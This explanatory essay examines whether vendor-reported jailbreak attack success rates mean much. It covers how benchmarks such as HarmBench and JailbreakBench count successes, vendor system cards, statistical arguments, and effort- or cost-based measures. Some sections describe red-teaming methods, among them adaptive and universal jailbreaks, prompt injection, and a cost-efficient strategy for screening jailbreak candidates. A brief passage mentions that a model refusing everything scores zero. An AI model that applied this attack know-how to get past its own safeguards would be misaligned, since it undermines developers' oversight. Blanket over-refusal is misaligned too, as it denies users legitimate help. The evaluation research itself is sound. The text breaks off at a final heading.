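# Whether vendor-reported attack success rates on public jailbreak benchmarks are informative

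## How an attack success rate is produced

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to refuse some requests, like those for help with a fraud or instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce the prohibited content despite this training. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, researchers attack it with each request in a suite, which is a fixed and published set of harmful requests, and count the successes. The share of requests that succeed is the attack success rate, or ASR.

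AI developers now publish attack success rates with their models, as do firms that sell filters and other safeguards. The published rates are often zero or a few per cent. How much a low rate shows is disputed, and much of the dispute is about how testers calculate it. Two testers can count correctly from the same set of responses, given by one system to one test suite, and still report rates of 10% and 40%.

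### Counting the same responses in different ways

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak as any prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true. Here LLM(P) is the target model's response to the prompt, G is a harmful goal (one request in the suite), and JUDGE takes the response and the goal and returns true or false.

This definition leaves much to the judge, which may be a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The choice of judge can change the rate considerably. The definition also doesn't address whether the content would work in practice or whether the attacker could have found it in a library.

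Now let a suite contain n goals, and let the tester make up to K attempts on each, an attempt being one response drawn from the system. Write J<sub>ik</sub> = 1 if the judge rules attempt k on goal i a success, and 0 if not. On one convention a goal counts as broken if any attempt on it passes the judge:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{goal}}(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(J_{i1},\dots,J_{iK})$$

The other convention pools all the responses and ignores which goal they belong to:

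$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_{ik}$$

In a hypothetical test, an attacker makes five attempts at each of ten goals. The system resists every attempt on the first six. The attacker succeeds on the seventh goal only at the fourth attempt, on the eighth only at the second, on the ninth at the third and fifth, and on the tenth at every attempt except the third. There are at least four defensible ways to report these eight successes in fifty attempts.

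| What the tester counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on each goal only | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All responses, pooled | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Responses pooled, but stopping work on a goal once it breaks | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Goals broken by any of five attempts | 4 of 10 | 40% |

If every goal gets the same number of attempts, K, the per-goal rate is at least as high as the pooled rate. The two are equal only if the attempts at each goal either all succeed or all fail. The per-goal rate can rise but not fall as K grows, so it means little unless the tester states K.

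The JailbreakBench archive has a real example of this ambiguity. One record, for a goal about phishing, shows 30 queries to the target model, a first success on the fifth, and the verdict "jailbroken". Counted by goal, that is one success out of one. A rate pooled over queries can't be calculated from the record, because it has no field for how many of the 30 succeeded.

### HarmBench, from request to score

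Much of today's practice follows *HarmBench*. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks, and they created HarmBench to fix this. Its published scores are for models of the Llama 2 generation and are not evidence about the systems on sale in 2026.

The goals came first. Mazeika and colleagues gathered the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, had GPT-4 condense them into one summary, and then wrote requests by hand with the summary as a guide. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for honest reasons, since a developer would hardly want its model to refuse those. The finished suite has 510 goals, which the paper calls behaviours:

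- 200 standard goals, each a self-contained request of the kind found in older suites
- 100 contextual goals, which come with a passage of background text that the request refers to
- 100 copyright goals, which ask for protected text
- 110 multimodal goals, which come with an image.

The goals fall into seven subject categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. Developers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of the goals and must leave the other 410 for the test. This rule relies on developers' good faith, because the test goals are public too.

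HarmBench's contextual goals address the concern that a model that "fails" may only have repeated what a search engine would have found. One of the paper's authors sampled 20 goals from each of several suites and tried to satisfy them with Google. This worked for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of the sampled HarmBench contextual goals. The check was small and relied on one searcher, but it shows that a successful attack in one suite can represent much less harm than a successful attack in another.

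With the goals in place, a test runs in three steps.

An attack method turns each goal into one or more test cases, which are the inputs sent to the model. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 methods from 12 papers. Some need the model's weights, some only need to send it messages, some reuse inputs developed against another model, and one is a collection of human-written jailbreaks.

The model then answers each test case. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same input always gives the same output. This is less realistic for products that sample their answers, which may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. HarmBench also fixes the length of the answer at 512 tokens. Earlier papers had no standard length, and under their keyword-based judges the choice of length alone changed the ASR by up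 to 30%.

The final step is to judge whether each attack succeeded. For everything except copyright, the judge is Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, which Mazeika and colleagues trained further to tell success from failure. A response counts as a success if it carries out the request or is a clear attempt to do so. Faulty code therefore counts if it is an evident attempt at the harmful program, since the aim is to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. Copyright goals have a stricter test: a program compares hashes (short numerical fingerprints) of the output and the protected text, and only actual reproduction counts. The threshold for success can therefore differ considerably between goals in the same suite. Mazeika and colleagues also tested candidate judges on awkward cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies, and many judges from earlier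 papers did badly on these.

For a goal y, an attack method g and a model f, the score is the share of the N test cases that the classifier c marks as successful, with x<sub>i</sub> for a test case and f<sub>T</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) for the model's answer of T tokens:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(f_T(x_i),y)$$

This is the pooled convention, applied goal by goal. The formula also includes the attack method, so an ASR describes a model under a given attack rather than the model alone. The choice of attack makes a large difference in practice. Every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried did poorly against at least one model, and no model resisted all of the attacks.

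Direct Request, one of HarmBench's methods, sends the model the harmful goal with nothing added. It measures whether the model refuses an open request, but a person who means to misuse the model can go on to try other methods. Scores reported under HarmBench's name often don't make this distinction clear. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has a "HarmBench" column. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue page from another Stanford group, HELM sends the 400 text goals unaltered and grades the replies with its own classifier, while the original evaluation applies 16 methods to the goals and uses the Llama 2 judge. Models varied in how well they refused even the unaltered goals, with scores from 0.40 to 0.98 (1 is best) in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). A company that quotes 2% "on HarmBench"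 could mean either procedure, so the reader has to find out which one it used.

### Three other suites

Vendors and researchers also use three smaller or older collections. Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023, together with an automated attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduced a request set and scoring method in response to inflated claims by attackers. Many papers had reported success rates near 100%, but on closer reading the "successful" responses often contained little of use. Chao and colleagues created JailbreakBench.

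| Suite | Harmful requests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | To test whether one automated attack works across a broad range of harmful instructions |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | To score how much specific, usable harmful information a response contains |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless requests on the same topics | To compare attacks and defences reproducibly, with an archive of prompts and a public leaderboard |

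JailbreakBench includes harmless counterparts to its harmful requests because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Testing the system on legitimate requests is the only way to detect this.

The fewer goals a benchmark has, the more each one affects the attack success rate. Each goal counts for one percentage point on JailbreakBench, which has 100, and about a fifth of a point on AdvBench. A rate of 0.4% on all 100 JailbreakBench goals therefore cannot be a per-goal rate from a single run. It must come from pooling attempts or averaging over several runs.

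The suites also overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the other 55% themselves. Mazeika and colleagues modelled their 200 standard goals on AdvBench and the same competition. Low rates on all of these suites are therefore weaker corroboration than low rates on independent suites would be, because a developer that has dealt with the AdvBench requests has also dealt with part of the other suites.

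### Vendors and their reasons

A rate is vendor-reported if it comes from the maker or seller of the tested system, or from a firm that either one commissioned. OpenAI's figures for its own models qualify, as do a security company's figures for its own filter. Commissioned work can be harder to identify. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Yucesoy and Erdogan, 2026) reports tests of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The firm Superagent wrote the study, and Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned and published it. Such a study is vendor-reported only if the company that commissioned it sells access to the tested models. A security company that tests other firms' models, as Cisco does, is not their vendor, though alarming results could help it sell its own products.

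Vendors have several reasons to publish. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that openness helps developers coordinate on safety, helps governments write sensible laws, and keeps the public informed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* says that model providers want to prove their products are secure, but that corporate customers struggle to interpret the results because the methods differ so much. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic reported success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts. OpenAI also has an internal use for such tests, because its own rules allow it to release a dangerous model only with adequate safeguards. These motives affect which figures a company publishes and how prominently, though they do not make the figures false.

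Reporting a single, simple number is also conventional. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) observe that widely used safety benchmarks give a single ASR from single-turn prompts, in which the attacker sends only one message. Multi-turn testing, in which the attacker carries on a conversation, takes more work, and its results are harder to fit into one cell of a table.

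### What two vendors disclose

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know at least the number of goals, the number of attempts on each, the judge, the types of attack, the configuration of the tested system, and an interval for the statistical uncertainty. Documents from two vendors show how many of these details become public.

xAI published its card for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker version of its Grok 4 model, in September 2025. The main table lists an "answer rate", the share of harmful requests that the model answered, of 0.00 for plain requests. With a "user jailbreak" the rate is again 0.00. With a "system jailbreak" it is 0.00 when the model reasons before it answers and 0.01 when it does not. The requests come from xAI's own refusal set, which covers twelve kinds of serious crime, and not from a public suite.

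OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model on general release, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short document for general readers, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no jailbreak rate. It refers readers to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for that. The card reports a static test, in which the attacks were fixed in advance, and an adaptive test, in which an automated attacker revised its approach based on the model's replies.

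| | xAI, Grok 4 Fast card | OpenAI, safety overview | OpenAI, full system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.00 to 0.01 | None | 1.7% to 8.5% by category (static test) |
| Number of goals | None stated | None stated | None stated for the jailbreak tests |
| Attempts per goal | None stated | None stated | Adaptive test: results for a range of attempt budgets |
| Judge | None named | None named | A scoring criterion for the adaptive test, no judge named |
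| Attack types | Two labels, without explanation | General mention of internal and external testing | Prompts from attacker models; adaptive multi-turn attackers |
| Configuration | Model with a safety system prompt | None stated | Model alone, without production safeguards |
| Interval | None | None | 95% intervals on the static test |

xAI's table omits the size of the request set, which makes an entry of 0.00 hard to interpret because the rates are rounded to two decimal places. That entry could hide four failures on a set of 1,000 requests, but would mean no failures on a set of 100.

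OpenAI's card gives much more detail. It omits the number of prompts, but readers can estimate it from the interval. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, with an interval of about five points either way. That corresponds to about 360 prompts, if the prompts were independent and OpenAI used the standard formula. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, gives the card's 91.5% cybersecurity refusal rate for Astra but omits its interval of 88.4% to 94.4%.

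xAI's 0.00 and the 8.5% of successful attacks implied by OpenAI's figure come from different test conditions, so they do not show that Grok 4 Fast was the safer model. xAI tested its model with a hidden instruction that states the safety policy and warns against jailbreaks. xAI also runs filters on incoming messages, but it is unclear from the card whether they were on during the test. OpenAI switched off the extra classifiers that protect the real product, which should make its rates higher than users would encounter. OpenAI also used hard prompts, which attacker models had produced specifically to break earlier GPT models.

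That construction also complicates the comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The prompts were aimed at the older models, so OpenAI warns that those models' low scores are to be expected. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra gets to "move last". Much of the gap may still be genuine, since OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data.

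The card uses both ways of counting. The adaptive jailbreak test follows the per-goal convention, so the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card's section on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page, has one result of each kind. OpenAI's internal test averages over single queries and found that Astra's defense succeeded 99.79% of the time, which is an attack success rate of about 0.2%. The security firm Gray Swan, working with OpenAI on a set of 1,810 attacks, estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so the way of counting cannot explain the whole difference, but readers would get a very different impression of the product depending on which number they saw.

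The newer card also reports that four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks of Astra with its safeguards in place, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. To meet them, an attack must unlock behaviour the policies forbid, and OpenAI also takes into account how far the attack weakens the model's abilities. The firms had more visibility than an ordinary user, including feedback on which layer had blocked an attempt. OpenAI doesn't give the number of goals or attempts, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from this result. OpenAI also doesn't treat the result as proof that no jailbreak exists. In the same passage, it calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says that testing continues after release.

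## The main views on what a reported rate shows

Suppose a vendor attacks its model with all 520 requests in AdvBench, the judge finds no failures, and the vendor reports an ASR of 0%. Some researchers regard this as real evidence of safety and think anyone can calculate how strong it is. Others doubt that the 0% measures safety well enough to compare the model with another system. Some testers would instead ask how much time or money an outsider needs to break the model.

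### A clean result as evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. She accepts much of the criticism behind it, but thinks the useful question is which claims a given test can support. Her employer, the security company APIsec, has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument is elementary mathematics that readers can check line by line.

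She compares the hypothesis that the tested model has an unacceptable failure rate, p<sub>u</sub>, with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable one, p<sub>s</sub>, which is a fraction r of p<sub>u</sub>. She usually sets r to 0.5, because a halved failure rate is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

If the requests are independent trials, a model with failure rate p gets through one request without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n requests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Dividing this probability for the unacceptable model by the same probability for the acceptable one gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

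$$\Lambda_0=\frac{(1-p_u)^n}{(1-p_s)^n}=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety.

If a model gets through 520 requests without a failure, and an unacceptable model would fail on 1% of them and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)<sup>520</sup>, or about 0.073. A person who began at even odds should now give the unacceptable hypothesis a probability of about 7%. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is about 0.77, and the same person should move only from 50% to about 44%. The same result is weaker evidence at the lower rates because even the unacceptable model would get through 520 requests without a failure more often than not.

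Kaur expresses the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. This lets her compare a clean result with a single failure in the same test. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{n\,p_u(1-p_u)^{n-1}}{n\,p_s(1-p_s)^{n-1}}=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

For 520 requests and a halved failure rate, her figures are as follows.

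| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean result, in bits | One failure, in bits | Hypothesis that one failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 | 2.77 | Acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 | 0.88 | Acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.63 | Unacceptable |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.96 | Unacceptable |
| 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.996 | Unacceptable |

At 1% the clean result carries more evidence than the single failure, and at 0.1% it carries less. The two are equal at what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

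$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

The crossing rate is about 0.13% for a suite the size of AdvBench. It is inversely proportional to the suite's size, n, so a suite ten times larger would have a rate ten times lower.

Kaur describes this in the abstract as zero failures "outweighing a single reproduced failure" when harm is common enough. That is true but easy to misread, because at a 1% rate both results suggest that the model is acceptable. The unacceptable model should fail about five times in 520 requests and the acceptable model between two and three times, so one failure is evidence for the acceptable model and zero failures is stronger evidence. Kaur explains in the body of the paper that one failure starts to favour the safer hypothesis at twice the crossing rate, which is about 0.27% here. Zero failures outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the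 rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

A failure that others can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the prohibited content. Kaur concedes that no number of clean results can prove that it cannot, since rare failures are almost as likely to have been missed as to be absent.

### How many requests a claim needs

The formula can also be solved for the number of requests a clean test needs to shift the odds by a chosen factor. The table is again based on a halved failure rate.

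| Shift in the odds towards safety | At a 1% rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the required shift from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might think it a hundred times worse to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who thinks this and starts from even odds would need a hundredfold shift. AdvBench is too small to provide that at any of the rates in the table, but it is large enough for a tenfold shift at 1%. Kaur notes that even a tenfold claim is stronger than anything developers now assert in their system cards.

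Kaur also takes 100,000 independent requests as a practical ceiling. For failure rates below about 0.0014%, a clean test of that size can't halve the odds, and she advises the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that failures such as those involving biological weapons are this rare, because nobody has settled how common they are.

This argument is limited because the strength of a clean result can be computed only after someone has chosen p<sub>u</sub>, and published estimates of failure rates for leading models are sparse, as Kaur acknowledges. A vendor that chooses 1% can correctly calculate that its clean run on AdvBench is substantial evidence, while a critic who considers even one failure in a thousand unacceptable can correctly calculate that the same run is nearly worthless. The upper bound that a clean result puts on the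 failure rate doesn't require choosing p<sub>u</sub>, but it is a weaker kind of claim.

### Why a test must discriminate

Up to this point the calculation treats the failure rate as a property of the model. Kaur then corrects this, since the rate also depends on the attack, the judge, the threat model and the way the tester samples responses. She writes q<sub>1</sub> for the probability that a test procedure draws harmful content from an unacceptable model, and q<sub>0</sub> for the same probability with an acceptable one. When an attack fails, the evidence in bits is

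$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

She calls this quantity "discrimination". In one of her invented examples, a team of attackers breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure by this team provides 3.17 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts with a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team instead broke 90% of both kinds, its failure to break a particular model would provide no evidence, because it would be equally likely to fail against either kind.

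A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a test. If nine in ten candidates fail an exam whether or not they studied, the exam is hard but doesn't show who studied. In one of Kaur's examples, a team that breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones runs five attack campaigns. If all five fail, they provide a total of 2.92 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, which is less than the single campaign above.

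To use this measure, a tester has to estimate both probabilities. Estimating q<sub>1</sub> requires attacking a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests break these models. Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Few readers of a system card can therefore apply her strongest advice today.

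### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's formulas apply only when trials are roughly independent. Trials in benchmark suites don't quite meet this condition, because suite authors write many requests from the same templates. If AdvBench consisted of groups of ten similar requests, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same group, a standard correction would reduce its 520 requests to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. The evidence from a clean result at a 1% rate would fall from 3.78 bits to roughly 2. Kaur supplies the correction and warns that using the reduced number in her formula gives only an approximation.

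Adaptive attacks violate the assumption more completely. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial under Kaur's rules. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting those messages as a hundred trials.

Training can also link all the trials. If a developer has trained its model to refuse the AdvBench requests specifically, the model will pass all 520 whether or not it is safe in other respects. In Kaur's terms, q<sub>1</sub> has fallen towards q<sub>0</sub>, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety however many requests the suite contains.

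The formulas also require a fixed scoring rule, because a stricter judge produces a higher failure rate from the same responses. Kaur's theorems hold for any judge, but only at the failure rate that judge produces, so two vendors with different judges may belong in different rows of her tables. Kaur also sees a benefit in this, since a more sensitive judge can allow a test of practical size to detect a rare kind of harm.

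Even if all of this is in order, the result applies only to the requests in the benchmark. Kaur accepts that zero failures on one set of requests put no upper bound on the failure rate for other requests unless something connects the two sets.

### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. All six authors work at Microsoft.

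They explain the problem with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. The difference among these patients is clear, but the claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients who were not in the trial. The observed 65% is an estimate of the survival rate that the treatment would produce in the whole patient population. That population rate is the estimand, which the researchers want to know but can't observe directly. Even a perfect estimate might not show that the treatment is better, because side effects and cost may matter as well as survival.

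An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. Before asking how accurate it is, a reader has to know what it estimates, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often leave this unclear. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) They propose that testers first write down a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which states exactly which responses count as harmful
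- a distribution of goals, which states what harmful requests the claim covers and how often each kind occurs
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

In practice, a judge stands in for the success criterion, often poorly, and the benchmark suite stands in for the distribution of goals. The tester must also choose how to combine attempts into a score, since the success rate per attempt and the success rate per goal are different quantities.

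### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities being estimated would be worth comparing even if they were known exactly. In the clinical example, comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would fail this test, and a larger trial would not help. Published work on jailbreaks contains similar mistakes, such as comparing an attack that had 392 tries at each request with an attack that had one.

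Comparisons between subject categories have the same weakness. Suite designers rarely adjust requests for difficulty, so a model may get a much easier test on adult content than on hate speech. This criticism would apply to reading the range of 1.7% to 8.5% across categories in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra as a ranking of the model's weak points.

Their other condition is measurement validity, which requires the reported rate to accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. A benchmark can fail this condition by including requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another research team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly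 would not, and the other seven were borderline. The other team had reported an ASR above 80% on two OpenAI models in that category and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

The judge can introduce errors as well. Let α be the true probability of a harmful response, let TPR be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches, and let FPR be the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. For one response per request, the expected rate is

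$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from the paper, two systems each give harmful responses half of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected ASR is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This can happen if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

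Under this formula, if a system never gives a harmful response, α is zero and the expected ASR equals the judge's false-positive rate. A vendor's reported rate of 2% could therefore come from a model that fails on 2% of requests, or from a model that never fails and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of its responses. A judge that misses most harmful responses will instead make a weak model look strong.

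Chouldechova and colleagues don't criticize all red teaming. A tester who finds one serious failure has proved that it can happen, and can report it without a theory of measurement.

### Tracking one system over time

These conditions may ask too much of a developer that only wants to know whether its model is improving. Suppose the developer runs the same suite, attacks and judge on every new version. The suite may be unrepresentative and the judge may make mistakes, but if the judge's error rates stay constant, the formula above gives

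$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_2)-\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_1)=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)$$

As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the expected reported rate falls only when the true rate on those requests falls, so the developer can learn the direction of the change even if both reported rates are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues formally present their pair of conditions as sufficient, but they also write that comparing measurements requires a high degree of validity. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out this comparison, even though the comparison is useful to the developer.

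Chouldechova and colleagues respond that repeating a procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison. In their example, a team adds the benchmark to the training data between two versions of a system without the evaluators knowing. The evaluators run an identical test but can no longer tell from the result which version is better. A judge's errors may also change when a new version words its answers differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol had a related problem, because attackers had built the prompts it used to break older models.

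A developer can check most of this. It knows what went into the training data, and it can have people review a sample of the judge's decisions for each version. Customers usually can't check either, so a falling attack success rate is better evidence for the developer than for the public.

Kaur's own figures partly support Chouldechova and colleagues on comparisons between models. She calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. So even with a perfect judge and a representative suite, most public benchmarks are too small to rank two good models, although a clean result can still be informative about a single model. Kaur criticizes Chouldechova and colleagues for not quantifying the missing evidence.

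### Effort instead of a rate

Some testers measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, which is an approach that works across many harmful requests. They reason that a person who wants a model's help with a weapon tries many approaches and reuses the first one that works, rather than sending one request from a list and giving up after a refusal. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the model's high refusal rate against other attacks offers little protection.

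The strongest evidence for this approach is in the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government-led testing, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By the time of publication, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Whether experts can break a system therefore doesn't distinguish a strong system from a weak one, as Kaur's measure of discrimination would predict. However, the time experts needed did distinguish two systems released six months apart. They broke one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours to break the other, which required them to develop a new attack.

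Hours of work also relate more directly to harm than a percentage does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might connect the two. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice do large-scale damage.

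Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests the assistant has fulfilled for each member against the hours that member has spent evading the safeguards. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately. For example, it lets red-team members keep their accounts, but each time a member would have been banned, it adds the estimated time needed to get a new account to that member's total.

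Let Q be the number of requests that an attacker would make per day without any safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Let p<sub>pre</sub>(t) and p<sub>post</sub>(t) be the attacker's chance of success after time t without and with safeguards. The model assumes that safeguards only cause delay:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

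Suppose that an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day. Without safeguards, this attacker would reach a certain chance of success on day 20. If the safeguards cost another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance only on day 60, and some attackers will have given up before then. The developer estimates how many give up, and turns the result into an expected amount of harm per year:

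$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and f<sub>T</sub> describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds. An ASR has no obvious place in this calculation because it contains no information about time.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

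A model's resistance to jailbreaks can also be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as chemistry. The cost is roughly the price of an attempt, multiplied by the number of attacks the attacker tries before one works and by the number of attempts needed to test each attack. The hypothetical attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the remaining candidates on about a hundred requests. The method also discounts near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick give an attacker fewer real options than ten different tricks.

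When Timm and colleagues find no universal jailbreak, they report a lower bound on the cost of finding one instead of an infinite cost. For the best-defended models, they state with 95% confidence that an attacker who followed their method would need to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. A vendor that reports zero failures could similarly state how hard its testers tried.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a compromise between the two kinds of measure. An ordinary ASR counts a successful attack the same whether it works at once or uses its whole query budget. The proposed score gives full credit for immediate success and deducts more for each additional step than for the one before. This distinguishes between models that both fail sometimes, but it adds nothing when a vendor reports zero, because an unsuccessful attack scores zero under both measures.

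### Whose effort?

Measured effort depends heavily on who is doing the work. The seven hours in the AI Security Institute's test were an expert's, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Another team of experts might have needed two hours or twenty.

FAR.AI's work shows how much an attacker's method and experience can matter. For cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues estimate a cost of $581 if the attacker screens candidates first, and about $6,200 if the attacker runs the full test on every candidate. Both estimates use the same model, attacks and judge. In a test of xAI's Grok 4.5, 500 combinations of techniques chosen by one experienced tester contained several times as many universal jailbreaks as 1,000 random combinations of the same techniques. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are for an attacker with FAR.AI's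 tools, and recommend using the estimates to rank models rather than as absolute costs.

Clymer and colleagues deal with the problem by setting requirements for the red team. Its members should on average be more competent than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for success, and own no shares in the developer. If these conditions hold, the red team should need less effort than a real novice would, so the measurement should err on the side of caution. But the developer still has to show that they hold, and the later steps rely on expert guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also doubt that it suits attacks in which a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

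Incentives can distort the measurement even when the testers are capable. In the large red-teaming exercise that Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants were paid once they obtained half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The paper acknowledges that better incentives might have led to more powerful attacks. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants reported their own development time. In both exercises the developer tested its own safeguards, so effort figures can be vendor-reported just as ASRs can.

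Measuring effort still requires a judge and a set of requests. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak includes an ASR threshold of 75%, and automated judges decide whether an attack has reached it. Effort also changes abruptly after release, so a single number from before release can't track it. The first person to discover a jailbreak may spend weeks on it, while anyone who later finds it on a forum spends minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to continue for as long as the product is on sale, and to search the internet and black markets for attacks as a criminal would.

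### Where the views part

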